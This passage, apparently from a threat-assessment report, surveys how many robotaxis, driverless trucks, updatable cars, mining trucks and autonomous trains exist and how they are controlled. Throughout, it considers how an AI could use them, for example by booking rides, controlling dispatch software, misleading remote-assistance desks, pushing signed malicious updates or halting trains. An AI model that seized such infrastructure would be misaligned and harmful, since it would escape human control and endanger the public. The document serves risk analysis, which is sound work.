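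The fleet of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is harder to count. The service covered 30 cities by October 2026, according to 潮涌AI (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu. Baidu reported more than 1,000 driverless cars in spring 2025 and about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. WeRide's cars in China complete 21 orders a day each, and Waymo's averaged about 19 in February 2026, based on totals in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). At a similar rate of 20 rides per car per day, Apollo Go would have needed nearly 1,800 cars in October 2025, and it has expanded since.

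There seems to be no reliable count for Tesla or Zoox, an Amazon company whose vehicle has no steering wheel. When Tesla started its service in Austin in June 2025, its "driverless" rides had an employee in the front passenger seat.

| | Robotaxis | Date in 2026 | Nobody at the wheel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 | November 30 | Yes, apart from cars on test |
| Pony AI | 2,768 | September 30 | Some; no split given |
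| WeRide | over 2,300 | October 31 | Some; no split given |
| Apollo Go | perhaps 2,000–3,500 | Late in the year | Probably most |
| Tesla, Zoox and others | perhaps 300–1,500 | Late in the year | Some |
| All robotaxis | about 12,000–15,000 | | |

The largest uncertainty is how many of Pony AI's and WeRide's roughly 5,000 cars run without attendants. If only a quarter do, and the other estimates are at their low end, about 7,000 driverless robotaxis are in service worldwide. If nearly all do, and the other estimates are at their high end, the total is about 14,000. Ten thousand is a reasonable middle figure.

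At the end of 2024 the world total was probably around 1,500. Waymo had about 700 cars, and the Chinese companies together probably had fewer than a thousand that ran without attendants. Growing from 1,500 to 10,000 in 23 months means doubling every eight or nine months, or every seven to ten months across the range above.

Waymo has recently grown much more slowly than that. Its June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026). At the pace since then, its fleet would take about two years to double. Yet Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, using part of the $5 billion it borrowed in October, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). To reach that target, it would have to add about 1,200 cars a month, roughly ten times its monthly rate between June and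 November. Pony AI's target of 3,500 vehicles by the end of 2026 is closer to its own recent pace.

### What the cars do

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week (Nusca 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). The most detailed records come from California, where companies report to the state's utilities commission. California had 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, which is about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

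Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September, 47.9% of them without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons: the fleet may have grown faster than demand, Waymo may be preparing new areas, and a pause in freeway service may have left cars badly distributed. If the fleet has already outgrown demand, money for more cars may not be the main limit on Waymo's growth.

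Empty cars are therefore an ordinary sight in these cities, and one on an unusual errand would attract little attention. An AI could send one to an address by booking a ride through an ordinary customer account, without breaking into any system. The car could carry a passenger or a bag, but someone would have to put the bag in and take it out.

The software drives well in most conditions. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. The software has had more trouble with unusual situations. On November 11, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a closed construction zone and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time in 2026, but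 its cars still operate on ordinary streets.

### Who controls the car

When a customer books a ride, the company's dispatch software chooses a car and sends it the pickup point and destination. The car's own computer does the driving, so the car can still drive if it loses its connection. To work out where the car is, the computer compares a detailed stored map with data from cameras and other sensors, often including lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It also tracks everything moving nearby, predicts where each person and vehicle will go, plans a path and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. It repeats this cycle many times a second.

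The company also sets a boundary around the area it has mapped and has permission to serve. Pony AI's service area in Guangzhou covers more than 1,000 square kilometres, almost nine times the size of San Francisco. An AI that controlled the dispatch software could send cars to any address inside the boundary. To send them further, it would also have to change the boundary, and the cars might drive badly on unmapped roads.

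Remote assistants handle situations that the car's software cannot classify with confidence. In early 2026, seven companies described this work in letters to the US senator Edward Markey. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that assistants at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, can only give the truck information or advice. If nobody answers a request, the truck pulls off the road.

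Waymo's letter describes the process for its cars. Suppose a fire engine blocks a street. The car's software sends a request, and the system assigns it to an available assistant with the right certificate. The assistant looks at the scene and may suggest a path around the fire engine. The software checks the path against what the sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, waits or rejects it. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the assistant then waits in a pool for a request from any other car. In most cases the software resolves the question before anyone answers.

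The companies give their assistants different powers:

| | What an assistant can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a path | A special team can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph; it had never done so outside training by February 2026 |
| Tesla | Change the path or destination, nudge the car forward or back, unlock the doors, restart the system | Can also drive the car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
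| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | The vehicle keeps control of its movements |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre outside the car's normal rules | No access to steering, brakes or speed |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes | The car will not proceed if it detects an obstacle |
| Aurora | Give a truck advice, for example about a road closure | No remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator |

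Tesla's system is the only one of these that lets an assistant drive a car remotely. Someone who took over a Tesla assistant's desk could drive a car slowly into a junction and leave it there. But the assistant can't choose which car to control, because Tesla's software connects them to one only after it assigns a request. The assistant also has to log in with a physical security device. An AI would therefore gain much more from controlling the assignment software than from controlling one assistant's account.

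All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants, but at least one vehicle did not. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. An intruder at an assistance desk could mislead a car in the same way.

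### How many people each vehicle needs

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Half of the assistants were in the Philippines. Keeping 70 positions staffed day and night takes roughly 300 full-time employees.

The seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their assistants step in. California's data have since given a partial figure for Waymo. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops from July to September, about 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or one every 200 miles. In February the average Waymo car drove about 190 miles a day, so each car probably needs such help about once a day.

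At that rate, the whole fleet in February would have produced about 2,800 stops a day, or fewer than two an hour for each assistant on duty. Assistants also do other jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean, so they may be busier than that. Still, one assistant could probably serve far more than 43 cars on a normal day. Waymo needs spare capacity for bad days. In December 2025, a surge of requests during a power cut contributed to its cars stopping in San Francisco.

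Waymo says its assistants are a relatively small part of the staff behind its fleet, which also includes mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security guards. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a Waymo depot worker who has to remove human faeces from the back seats. If a car breaks down or gets stuck in traffic, somebody has to drive it away or tow it. Even an open door can stop a robotaxi, and in early 2026 Waymo tried paying delivery couriers in Atlanta to close doors that passengers had left open. In that case, a company's software hires strangers to do a small physical job that its machines can't do, and an AI might do the same.

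Total staffing is much less certain than the number of assistants. Lou Tiancheng, Pony AI's technology chief, claims that 100 robotaxis need only three people for daily operations, but 潮涌AI notes that the company has not fully explained whether the three include remote assistants, engineers and head-office staff. At the end of 2025, Pony AI had 481 operations employees and a little over 1,100 robotaxis, or about 40 employees per 100 cars, although some of them probably worked on trucks. Outside China, WeRide's local partners supply the cars and run the depots, so counting only WeRide's own staff would miss much of the work.

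A fair guess is that 100 robotaxis need between 20 and 60 support workers, while 100 ordinary taxis need at least 100 drivers. Robotaxis still depend on people every day, however. An electric car that covers 190 miles a day needs charging about once a day, and at most depots a worker plugs it in. If the depot staff stopped working, most of the cars would probably run out of charge within two days.

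### Driverless trucks

Far fewer trucks than cars run without a driver. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 and later added a route of about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso. For much of 2025, an observer sat in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's maker, so those trips do not count as driverless here, even though the software drove.

Aurora's trucks can run around the clock, and its remote assistants in Texas and Pennsylvania work 12-hour day and night shifts. American rules allow a human driver at most 11 hours at the wheel before a ten-hour break, so a driverless truck could cover almost twice the distance in a day. Aurora aimed to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. Kodiak, another American company, had around ten in late 2025, carrying sand to oil and gas wells, mostly on private roads. There seems to be no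 independent count of either company's driverless trucks in late 2026, but the American total is probably between 50 and 300.

In China, Pony AI has started mass production of a new heavy truck and is deploying it in Jiangmen and at the port of Mawan in Shenzhen, though it is still planning regular commercial service there. The company plans to put 500 to 1,000 trucks on long-distance, bulk cargo and port routes over two to three years, according to Ma (2026), in *Pony.ai’s autonomous-driving distance tops 100m km as China scales up L4 commercialization*. Pony AI has also begun deploying fully driverless light trucks with logistics companies in large cities.

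Pony AI's trucks brought in 120 million yuan from July to September 2026, slightly more than the 119 million from its robotaxi services, according to 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026). But the company has sold freight services for years with people in the cabs, and the new trucks had barely started work, so the revenue is poor evidence of how many trucks run with no one in the cab.

A driverless truck can move about 20 tonnes between two depots. People still inspect it, refuel it, attach the trailer and unload the goods. An AI could also move freight by booking an ordinary truck and driver. Driverless trucks would matter more if the AI had to do without human drivers, but there are still far too few of these trucks to replace even a small part of normal freight traffic.

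### Delivery vans

China's fleet of small driverless delivery vans has grown faster. The vans have no cab, travel at low speed and usually carry parcels from a sorting centre to a neighbourhood station. Neolix alone, one of the largest makers, reported more than 10,000 vans by late 2025, as many as the estimate for all driverless robotaxis a year later. WeRide has about 1,800 self-driving vehicles besides its robotaxis, including buses and street sweepers.

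The vans are easier to deploy than robotaxis because they carry no passengers and can repeat the same short routes. They are also less useful for other tasks. A typical van has no arm or lifting equipment, so workers load it at the sorting centre and unload it at the station.

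## Passenger cars that can be updated over the internet

About 338 million passenger cars had an active built-in mobile connection at the end of 2025, according to the market research firm Berg Insight. That is more than 30,000 cars for every driverless robotaxi. Most use the connection for maps, music, diagnostic data and requests from the owner's phone. Only around ten million private cars can steer, brake and accelerate through traffic by themselves, and their drivers still have to watch the road.

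### How many cars, layer by layer

Only the first figure in the table is a published count. The rest are estimates, explained below.

| Layer | Cars worldwide | Date | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in mobile connection | 338 million | End of 2025 | Any car with an active connection |
| Some updates over the air | perhaps 135–230 million | End of 2025 | Often only maps or the central screen |
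| Over-the-air updates to driving software | at least 15 million, perhaps several times that | Late 2026 | Steering, brakes, motor or driver assistance |
| Brakes or steering that accept electronic commands | several hundred million | Late 2026 | Usually commands from inside the car; many have no modem |
| Driving under supervision | perhaps 7–15 million | Late 2026 | Follows a route while a driver watches |

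Connected cars outnumber the cars that AI could drive by a factor of at least 20.

Carmakers shipped 72.6 million connected cars in 2025, 83% of all new cars. Berg Insight's *Number of Connected Cars with Embedded OEM Telematics Systems* (2025) counted 286.6 million subscribers a year earlier, and the total has grown by only about 51 million since that count. Scrapped cars and lapsed subscriptions probably explain much of the gap between shipments and growth, although the two reports describe what they count differently. Electronics Media's *Connected Car Forecast* estimates 362 million connected cars for 2024, about a fifth of all cars on the road. Berg Insight expects growth of 11.5% a year, which would double its total in a little over six years.

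Not all connected cars can receive updates. In the first half of 2026, nearly 90% of new battery-electric cars and about 49% of new combustion cars in 45 countries could receive them, according to JATO's *What global adoption trends for SDVs reveal about automotive competition*. Battery-electric cars made up 17% of sales. If hybrids can be updated at the same rate as combustion cars, about 56% of new cars can receive updates, or two thirds of those with a connection. Applying that share to all 338 million connected cars gives about 230 million, which is probably too high because older connected cars are less likely to accept updates.

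ABI Research's *A Smooth Journey to Next-Generation Vehicles Depends on Automotive Over-the-Air (OTA) Updates* gives the low end of the range, with a world total of 67.76 million updatable cars in 2023. Adding the shipments it forecasts would bring the total to about 135 million by the end of 2025. ABI's count may be too low, because S&P Global estimates that there are 69 million in the United States alone, according to Slashdot's *Tesla's Lead in Car Software Updates Remains Unchallenged* (2025).

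Many of these updates cannot change the software that controls the brakes. The International Energy Agency's *Vehicle software and software-defined vehicles* (2026) explains that a traditional car has a separate controller for each function, such as lighting or braking. Newer designs use a few central computers, which makes it easier to update nearly everything. All the models that now combine this design with extensive updates are battery-electric, and most come from companies that make only electric cars. Many other carmakers have merged the control of some functions but kept separate controllers for safety-critical ones. Ford abandoned its "fully networked vehicle" project in 2025, so the new design is not certain to spread.

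Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars (苏, 2026), and five Chinese start-ups (Li Auto, Leapmotor, XPeng, Nio and Xiaomi) had together delivered about five million by the end of 2025. That makes a rough minimum of 15 million cars with updatable driving software, less any that owners have scrapped. Older carmakers add more. BMW Group has used updates to change driving and driver-assistance functions, and Ford has sent its BlueCruise motorway system to electric cars it had sold years earlier (Ford, 2025). Both companies publish the number of updates delivered rather than the number of cars updated, so Ford's 1.7 million updates in Europe in half a year may have gone to far fewer cars.

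### Tesla's cars and the Chinese makers' cars

Tesla's driving system, FSD (Supervised), had 1.74 million active paying users at the end of September 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展*. At that rate, the number doubles in about 16 months. The figure includes people who paid once or pay monthly, but not free trials.

Many more Teslas could run FSD than have active users. In late 2025, when FSD had about a million active users worldwide, a US safety investigation covered around 3 million Teslas equipped with it, according to Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*. Roughly nine million cars, most of those Tesla has built since 2019, have the computer it calls AI3 or a later one. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes a reduced version of its latest driving software for AI3 cars in the United States and South Korea. A car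 can therefore move from one layer of the table to another through a payment and a download, with no physical work on the car.

Chinese fleets are harder to count because the makers change their definitions. BYD, the largest Chinese electric carmaker, had sold 2.85 million cars with its own God's Eye system or Huawei's equivalent by the end of March 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Li Yunfei Reveals BYD's Driver-Assistance Installed Base Exceeds 2.85 Million Units* (2026). BYD has since raised that figure to over 3.15 million. Yet more than a year earlier it had advertised 4.4 million cars with "L2+" assistance, according to Gasgoo's *BYD to equip entire vehicle lineup with God’s Eye*. That total must have included simpler systems, such as ones that only keep a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Even the narrower count includes many cars with a basic version of God's Eye for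 motorways and parking.

Other Chinese makers probably have several million more such cars. BYD now offers to cover, for one year, accidents that its newest city-driving system causes while the driver is using it properly. The offer shows that BYD expects few expensive crashes, but published crash rates would be better evidence of the system's safety.

None of these cars is a robotaxi. Tesla requires a driver to supervise its customers' cars, and its robotaxis had driven only about 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September, fewer than Waymo's robotaxis drive in California in a week. But some Teslas can already move with nobody inside. The owner uses a phone app to call the car across a car park and is supposed to keep it in view. A US investigation into this feature in January 2025 covered about 2.6 million cars. An AI that sent such a car further could use it for the same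 errands as a robotaxi, but people would still have to load and charge it.

### How an update reaches a car

Details vary by maker, but an update to driving software usually goes through six steps.

1. Engineers change the code, and a build server turns it into files for each of the car's controllers. They test the files on simulators and test vehicles.
2. The maker signs the files. A computer calculates a short fingerprint of each file and uses a private key, a secret number, to create a signature from it. Every car holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one.
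3. The update server offers the files to a small group of cars and then, if no faults appear, to more. Motor1's *Automakers Are Quietly Halting Weekly OTA Updates* reports that makers are also releasing updates less often as more of them alter how a car drives.
4. The car downloads the files over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection and checks the signature. If anyone has altered a file on the way, the check fails and the car rejects it.
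5. The owner usually gets a prompt on the screen to install or wait, as Consumer Reports explains. Before it changes driving software, the car checks that it is parked and has enough charge.
6. Many controllers have two storage areas, so the car can write the new version to one while the old version stays in the other. If the new version fails to start properly, the car goes back to the old one. This is called rollback. Makers also block returns to versions with known security holes, because an intruder could use those.

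A signature proves who approved a file, but not that the file is safe. An intruder who altered the code before it was signed would get a valid signature, and every car would accept the altered file. A staged release would expose an immediate fault, but might miss one set to appear weeks later.

Updates with accidental faults can also pass all of a car's checks. In October 2025, Jeep sent a faulty update to some of its Wrangler 4xe hybrids, and owners reported losing power while driving. The update was properly signed, and the cars verified, installed and ran it, although it could stop them on a motorway. Jeep later withdrew it and sent a correction.

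After Consumer Reports found in 2018 that Tesla's Model 3 took too long to stop, Tesla shortened the car's braking distance from 60 mph by about 19 feet with an over-the-air update. Carmakers also use these updates for recalls. More than 13 million vehicles in the United States had software-related recalls in 2024, 35% more than the year before, though many needed a visit to a dealer. Some of the largest recalls that Tesla handled over the air are listed here.

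| Date | Country | Cars | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | United States | about 2.03 million | More warnings for inattentive drivers |
| January 2024 | China | about 1.6 million | More warnings for drivers using automatic steering |
| February 2024 | United States | about 2.2 million | Larger warning symbols |
| July 2024 | United States | about 1.85 million | Detection of an unlatched bonnet |
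| February 2025 | United States | about 376,000 | Protection against losing power steering |

One company can change the software in two million cars over the internet, without a mechanic. That is about 450 times the number of cars in Waymo's fleet.

### From the modem to the brakes

A command from outside has to pass through several computers before it can slow a car. It arrives through a modem in the telematics unit, which handles the car's communications and often connects to the computer behind the central screen. A gateway computer usually sits between these and the controllers that drive the car. It connects the car's internal networks and forwards only certain kinds of message, so it might let through a request to unlock the doors but block a request to brake. Beyond the gateway, the brake controller runs a pump and valves that set the brake pressure at each wheel.

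On older internal networks, a controller cannot tell which computer sent a message, so an intruder who gets past the gateway can imitate any computer on the network. Many newer cars authenticate important messages with a code that the sender calculates using a secret key. Controllers may also refuse unsigned software and ignore some workshop commands while the car is moving.

These checks do little against an intruder who takes over a computer that already has permission to brake. The driver-assistance computer has that permission because it has to stop the car for pedestrians. In a car that drives itself under supervision, the same computer also steers and accelerates. The ten million or so cars in the smallest layer are therefore the most useful to an AI, provided it could replace their driving software or give it misleading inputs.

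### Drive-by-wire and the driver's power to override

Drive-by-wire means that electronic signals, rather than a mechanical link, control steering, braking or acceleration. People also use the term for cars that can accept such signals but keep the mechanical link. The difference determines what a driver can do if the software malfunctions.

| Function | Arrangement | If the software misbehaves |
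|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | A sensor reads the pedal; almost no new car has a cable | The driver can brake |
| Most brakes | The pedal pushes fluid; electronics can add or release pressure | The driver can usually still brake, but faulty valve commands could weaken the effect |
| Brake-by-wire with a fluid backup | The pedal sends a signal; a direct fluid link opens if the electronics fail | The backup helps if the car detects the fault |
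| Electric power steering | A motor helps to turn a mechanical column | The driver can push against the motor |
| Steer-by-wire without a column | The steering wheel only sends signals | The driver depends on the electronics |

Electronic brake control is very common because stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, needs it. The United States has required stability control on new cars since the 2012 model year, and the European Union has required it on all new cars since late 2014. Bosch, one of several suppliers, had made 250 million of these systems by 2020. Most new cars also have electric power steering, and any car with lane-keeping assistance lets a computer use the steering motor.

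Nearly all of these cars keep a steering column, so the driver can physically resist the steering motor. UN rules limit the force a driver needs to override lane-keeping assistance to 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. The motor is strong enough to turn the wheels of a stationary car, so software normally keeps its force within that limit. An intruder who changed the steering controller's software might remove the limit, and the driver would then have to overpower the motor to steer.

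Tesla's Cybertruck and Nio's ET9 have no steering column. Instead, they have duplicate motors, sensors and power supplies, so one broken part does not disable the steering. The duplicates give less protection against a malicious update if both sets run the same signed software. None of these differences matters when an AI is moving an empty car.

### Remote influence over moving cars

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while a journalist from Wired drove it. They cut its power on a motorway and later disabled its brakes at low speed. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. It could not update them over the air, so it posted the update to their owners on memory sticks.

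More recently, researchers have often found flaws in carmakers' online services rather than in the cars themselves. These services let owners lock, unlock or start their cars by phone, and 76% of new cars in the 45 countries JATO covers have them. In 2024 researchers showed that they could unlock and start millions of Kias, and in January 2025 others described similar access to Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan. Neither group gained control of steering or brakes, and both carmakers fixed the flaws.

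In 2025, the security company PCAutomotive remotely turned the steering wheel of a 2020 Nissan Leaf. It could do this while the car was moving, but an attacker first had to be near the car. The same year, Kaspersky, another security company, found a flaw at a contractor that exposed all the connected cars of one unnamed carmaker. Kaspersky concluded that an intruder could have changed gear or switched off the engine during a journey. Its finding is more worrying for this report because one weakness affected a whole fleet, although stopping cars is much easier than driving them to a destination.

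Ruter, the public transport authority in Oslo, tested a bus made by the Chinese company Yutong in 2025 and found that Yutong could remotely access the bus's battery and power controls for updates and diagnosis. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory use this access to stop the bus, but found no sign that it had ever done so.

### The rules

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to find, test and monitor security risks throughout a model's life. UN Regulation 156 requires them to record which software each car has, protect updates from tampering and make sure cars install them safely. In the European Union, both have applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan there rather than redesign its electronics to comply. Inspectors mainly assess the maker's procedures and a sample of its tests, so approval does not prove that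 a car has no flaws. The regulations do not cover most cars already on the road, and the United States does not apply them.

The main US rule bans certain Chinese and Russian technology from connected vehicles. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025) gives remote manipulation of vehicles as one reason for the ban. The rule covers communication systems and software that drives without a human. Supervised driving software seems to fall outside it, but the modem through which an intruder might reach that software is covered. The software ban began with the 2027 model year, and the hardware ban follows with the 2030 model year. Vehicles over 10,000 pounds and cars already on the road are exempt.

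Older Chinese software can also stay in new cars. DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) explains that the ban doesn't cover software written before March 17, 2026, unless a company under Chinese or Russian control alters or maintains it after that date. The original Chinese supplier therefore can't fix security holes in the software without bringing it under the ban. Carmakers can apply for exemptions, as Ford did for its Chinese-built Lincoln Nautilus, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026).

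Congress may soon write a broader ban into law. Cappelletti and Tang (2026) report in *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections* that the Senate delayed a bill in September because one senator objected to its 15% limit on Chinese ownership, which could have extended the ban to Mercedes-Benz. Leaders of both chambers have since agreed on a text that would block Chinese vehicles for at least 15 years. Stumpf reports in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that the House was due to vote in the second week of December 2026 and that the bill needed a two-thirds majority.

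Since February 2025, China has required carmakers to file updates with the authorities before releasing them, and to get approval for changes to automated driving functions. In April 2025, the industry ministry also told carmakers to update less often and to stop testing unfinished driving features on their customers. Mandatory standards for car security and software updates, similar to two UN regulations, took effect for new models in January 2026. Models already on sale have until 2028 to comply.

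## Driverless machines in mines and on farms

Roughly 8,000 driverless trucks were hauling coal, ore and waste rock around open-pit mines in mid-2026, about three quarters of them in China. Komatsu, a Japanese maker of heavy machinery, launched the first commercial driverless haulage system for mines in 2008, long before any city had a robotaxi service. Farms probably have 60,000 to 85,000 milking robots, but only a few thousand tractors and other field machines that work with nobody aboard.

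### Counting the haul trucks

The research firm GlobalData tracks these trucks mine by mine. The table's 2026 figures come from its *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), and the earlier figures come from the trade publication Mining Technology.

| | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Rest of the world | 1,518 | 1,742 | 1,841 |
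| World | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |

Australia had 1,024 autonomous mining trucks in 2025, Canada 344 and Chile 208. These counts include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which are equipped to run without a driver but may still have one. In 2025 Mining Technology forecast close to 5,000 trucks worldwide by the end of 2030, but the total passed that number more than four years early.

Chinese industry figures are higher. 人民网 (2026), the website of the People's Daily, reports that more than 4,000 driverless mining trucks were running in China at the end of 2025. By the end of June 2026 there were nearly 6,000, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *矿山生产向绿向智转型* (2026). Suppliers had shipped nearly 8,500 driving systems by then, so about 2,500 were presumably waiting to start work, under repair or out of use.

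The Chinese figure of 6,000 is probably closer to the truth. EACON, which supplies driving software for trucks of many makes, had more than 3,100 trucks running at the end of June, according to Economic Daily's *无人驾驶矿卡加快规模化落地* (2026). That is four fifths of GlobalData's total for China but just over half of 6,000, and EACON puts its own market share at just over half, according to 张 (2026). Adding GlobalData's figure for other countries to the 6,000 gives a world total of about 7,800.

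China's fleet is doubling in about a year or slightly less. The rest of the world's fleet grew 6% in the latest year, and at that rate would take about 12 years to double.

Chinese makers have also overtaken the older suppliers. Caterpillar and Komatsu led in 2025, according to GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector 2025 Industry Research* (2025). In 2026, GlobalData ranked two Chinese companies, Tonly and LGMG, ahead of both.

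| | Trucks | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Komatsu | 1,000 | Its largest class of truck, put into service from 2008 to April 2026 |
| Caterpillar | probably 700–900 | Estimated from its rank below Komatsu and the total outside China |
| Tonly and LGMG | no published count | Each has more than Komatsu in GlobalData's data |
| EACON (software) | over 3,100 | Running in June 2026, on trucks from several makers |
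| CiDi (software) | over 1,900 | All shipments up to June 2026 |

These figures overlap because a Tonly truck with EACON's software is counted in two rows. Skillings (2026), a mining trade publication, warns against adding up company totals. It reports that Tonly has agreed to deliver 800 driverless electric trucks to one customer in Xinjiang, but that figure is a target.

Komatsu's most common driverless truck carries 290 tonnes, according to Komatsu (2026), while the trucks in Tonly's 800-truck deal are in the 90-tonne class. One Komatsu truck can do the work of about three of Tonly's, so China's share of the material moved is smaller than its share of the trucks.

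### How a mine runs its trucks

A driverless truck finds its position by satellite. A fixed receiver at the mine corrects the signal, reducing the error to a few centimetres. The truck compares its position with a surveyed map of the haul roads, loading areas and dumps. The roads move as the pit grows, so the map needs constant updating. 环球网 reports that the Chinese power company Huaneng uses a shared map that its system can update within minutes.

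A dispatch program assigns each truck to an excavator and then to a dump, in a way meant to limit idle time for both trucks and excavators. It also reserves a stretch of road for the truck, which no other driverless truck may enter until the first has left. Junctions are harder, because letting one truck through can delay several others. *Cooperative Right-of-Way Assignment for Autonomous Mining Trucks* (2026) describes a learned method for choosing which truck goes first. Its developers tried the method at a large mine in Inner Mongolia.

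The truck drives itself within its stretch of road much as a robotaxi does, using lidar and cameras to detect obstacles. One supplier told CCTV that its system can recognise a 10-centimetre stone from 40 metres away. If something blocks the road or the radio link fails, the truck normally stops. Graders, water trucks and pickups usually still have drivers, so these vehicles carry transmitters that send their positions to the dispatch program. A human excavator operator typically marks where the truck should stop, fills it and sends it away.

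Staff in Perth run the Roy Hill iron ore mine, more than 1,000 km to the north (Shahid, *Roy Hill enters second decade of running Pilbara ore mine from Perth*, 2026). The mine's 78 trucks, converted to run without drivers, have moved over 500 million tonnes (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026). At the Shengli East No. 2 coal mine in Inner Mongolia, one platform dispatches 260 trucks, and an AI in control of it could send any of them to any point on the map. Some mines, including the Bayan Obo iron mine (张, 王 and colleagues, *白云鄂博铁矿 5G 网络条件下无人驾驶系统*), also have remote-driving links, which an AI could use to steer trucks directly.

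### What mines have gained

Most Chinese mines report that a driverless truck moves about as much as one with a driver. Shengli East No. 2 reports roughly equal output from the two. People's Daily Online (人民网) reports that driverless trucks reach 98% of human efficiency at one coal mine and 107% at another, and Huaneng claims 120% for its electric trucks. A mining company in Tangshan told CCTV that its trucks carry about 10% more than before and use 15% less energy. All these figures come from mines or their suppliers, who have an interest in reporting good results.

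Rio Tinto, an Anglo-Australian mining company, reported larger gains in Western Australia. In 2017 each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and loading and hauling cost about 15% less. Australian labour is expensive, and a truck without a driver doesn't stop for meals or shift changes.

The saving in labour is clearer. Nearly half the workers in a conventional open-pit mine work in haulage, according to 张, and Bayan Obo needed three or four drivers for each truck. At that rate, China's 6,000 driverless trucks do the work of about 18,000 to 24,000 drivers. Mines still need mechanics, controllers, excavator operators and people to maintain the roads.

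Evidence on safety is weaker. EACON reports more than 90 million kilometres over six years without a death or injury. That figure can't show how much safer the system is without a rate for comparable trucks with drivers, although taking thousands of drivers out of the pit must reduce the number of people at risk. Staff at Shengli East No. 2 acknowledge that their trucks still have trouble with extreme weather and damaged roads.

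### Rio Tinto's driverless railway

Rio Tinto also runs driverless trains between its iron ore mines and the coast of Western Australia. The system, AutoHaul, cost $940 million and became fully operational in June 2019. A typical train is about 2.5 km long, with three locomotives and 240 wagons that carry 106 tonnes of ore each, according to Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues in *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*.

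Rio Tinto expects to sell 323 to 338 million tonnes of ore from the region in 2026, according to Argus (2026). At about 25,000 tonnes a train, that is around 35 full trains a day. The railway had 57 sets of locomotives and wagons in 2019, of which 51 could run without a driver. According to Hitachi Rail's *A critical 24/7 operation*, an average round trip takes about 40 hours, including loading and unloading. At that rate, the 57 sets could make about 34 trips a day.

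A controller in Perth, about 1,500 km away, sets the route. Computers on the train and in the control centre manage the speed and keep trains apart. Lasers check level crossings for obstacles, and a train stops before reaching a blocked crossing. Sensors beside the track detect overheated bearings and dragging parts, because there is no driver to notice them.

Jackson, in Railway Gazette International, described how people and machines divided the work in 2019:

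| Task | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Loading | The train runs itself at most mines; drivers take it through the loading station at two |
| Starting the trip | A driver connects the train to the control centre, gets out and turns a switch on the outside |
| Main line | Computers drive |
| Steep climbs from three mines | Drivers provide extra locomotives |
| Ports and coastal yards | A driver takes charge of the train |
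| Breakdowns | Response teams along the line make small repairs or drive the train back |
| Maintenance | Staff in Perth read the alarms and request repairs; workshop staff carry them out |

Under this arrangement every train needs a driver at the port on every trip. If the drivers stopped work, the computers could still bring loaded trains to the coast, but nearly the whole fleet would be idle within about two days. A system can therefore run 90% of its trains "unattended" and depend completely on a small number of people.

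The railway's measured gains are mostly in time. On a section that takes about 25 minutes, human drivers' times varied by about five minutes either way, while the computers' times vary by 30 seconds. An ordinary train used to stop three times on a journey to change drivers, which added more than an hour, according to Rio Tinto. Drivers also travelled 1.5 million km a year by car to reach their trains, which the company considered a serious danger.

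An AI with a train controller's access could easily halt Rio Tinto's exports from the region. Making two trains collide would be harder, because a separate safety system controls which sections of track each train may enter.

### Tractors

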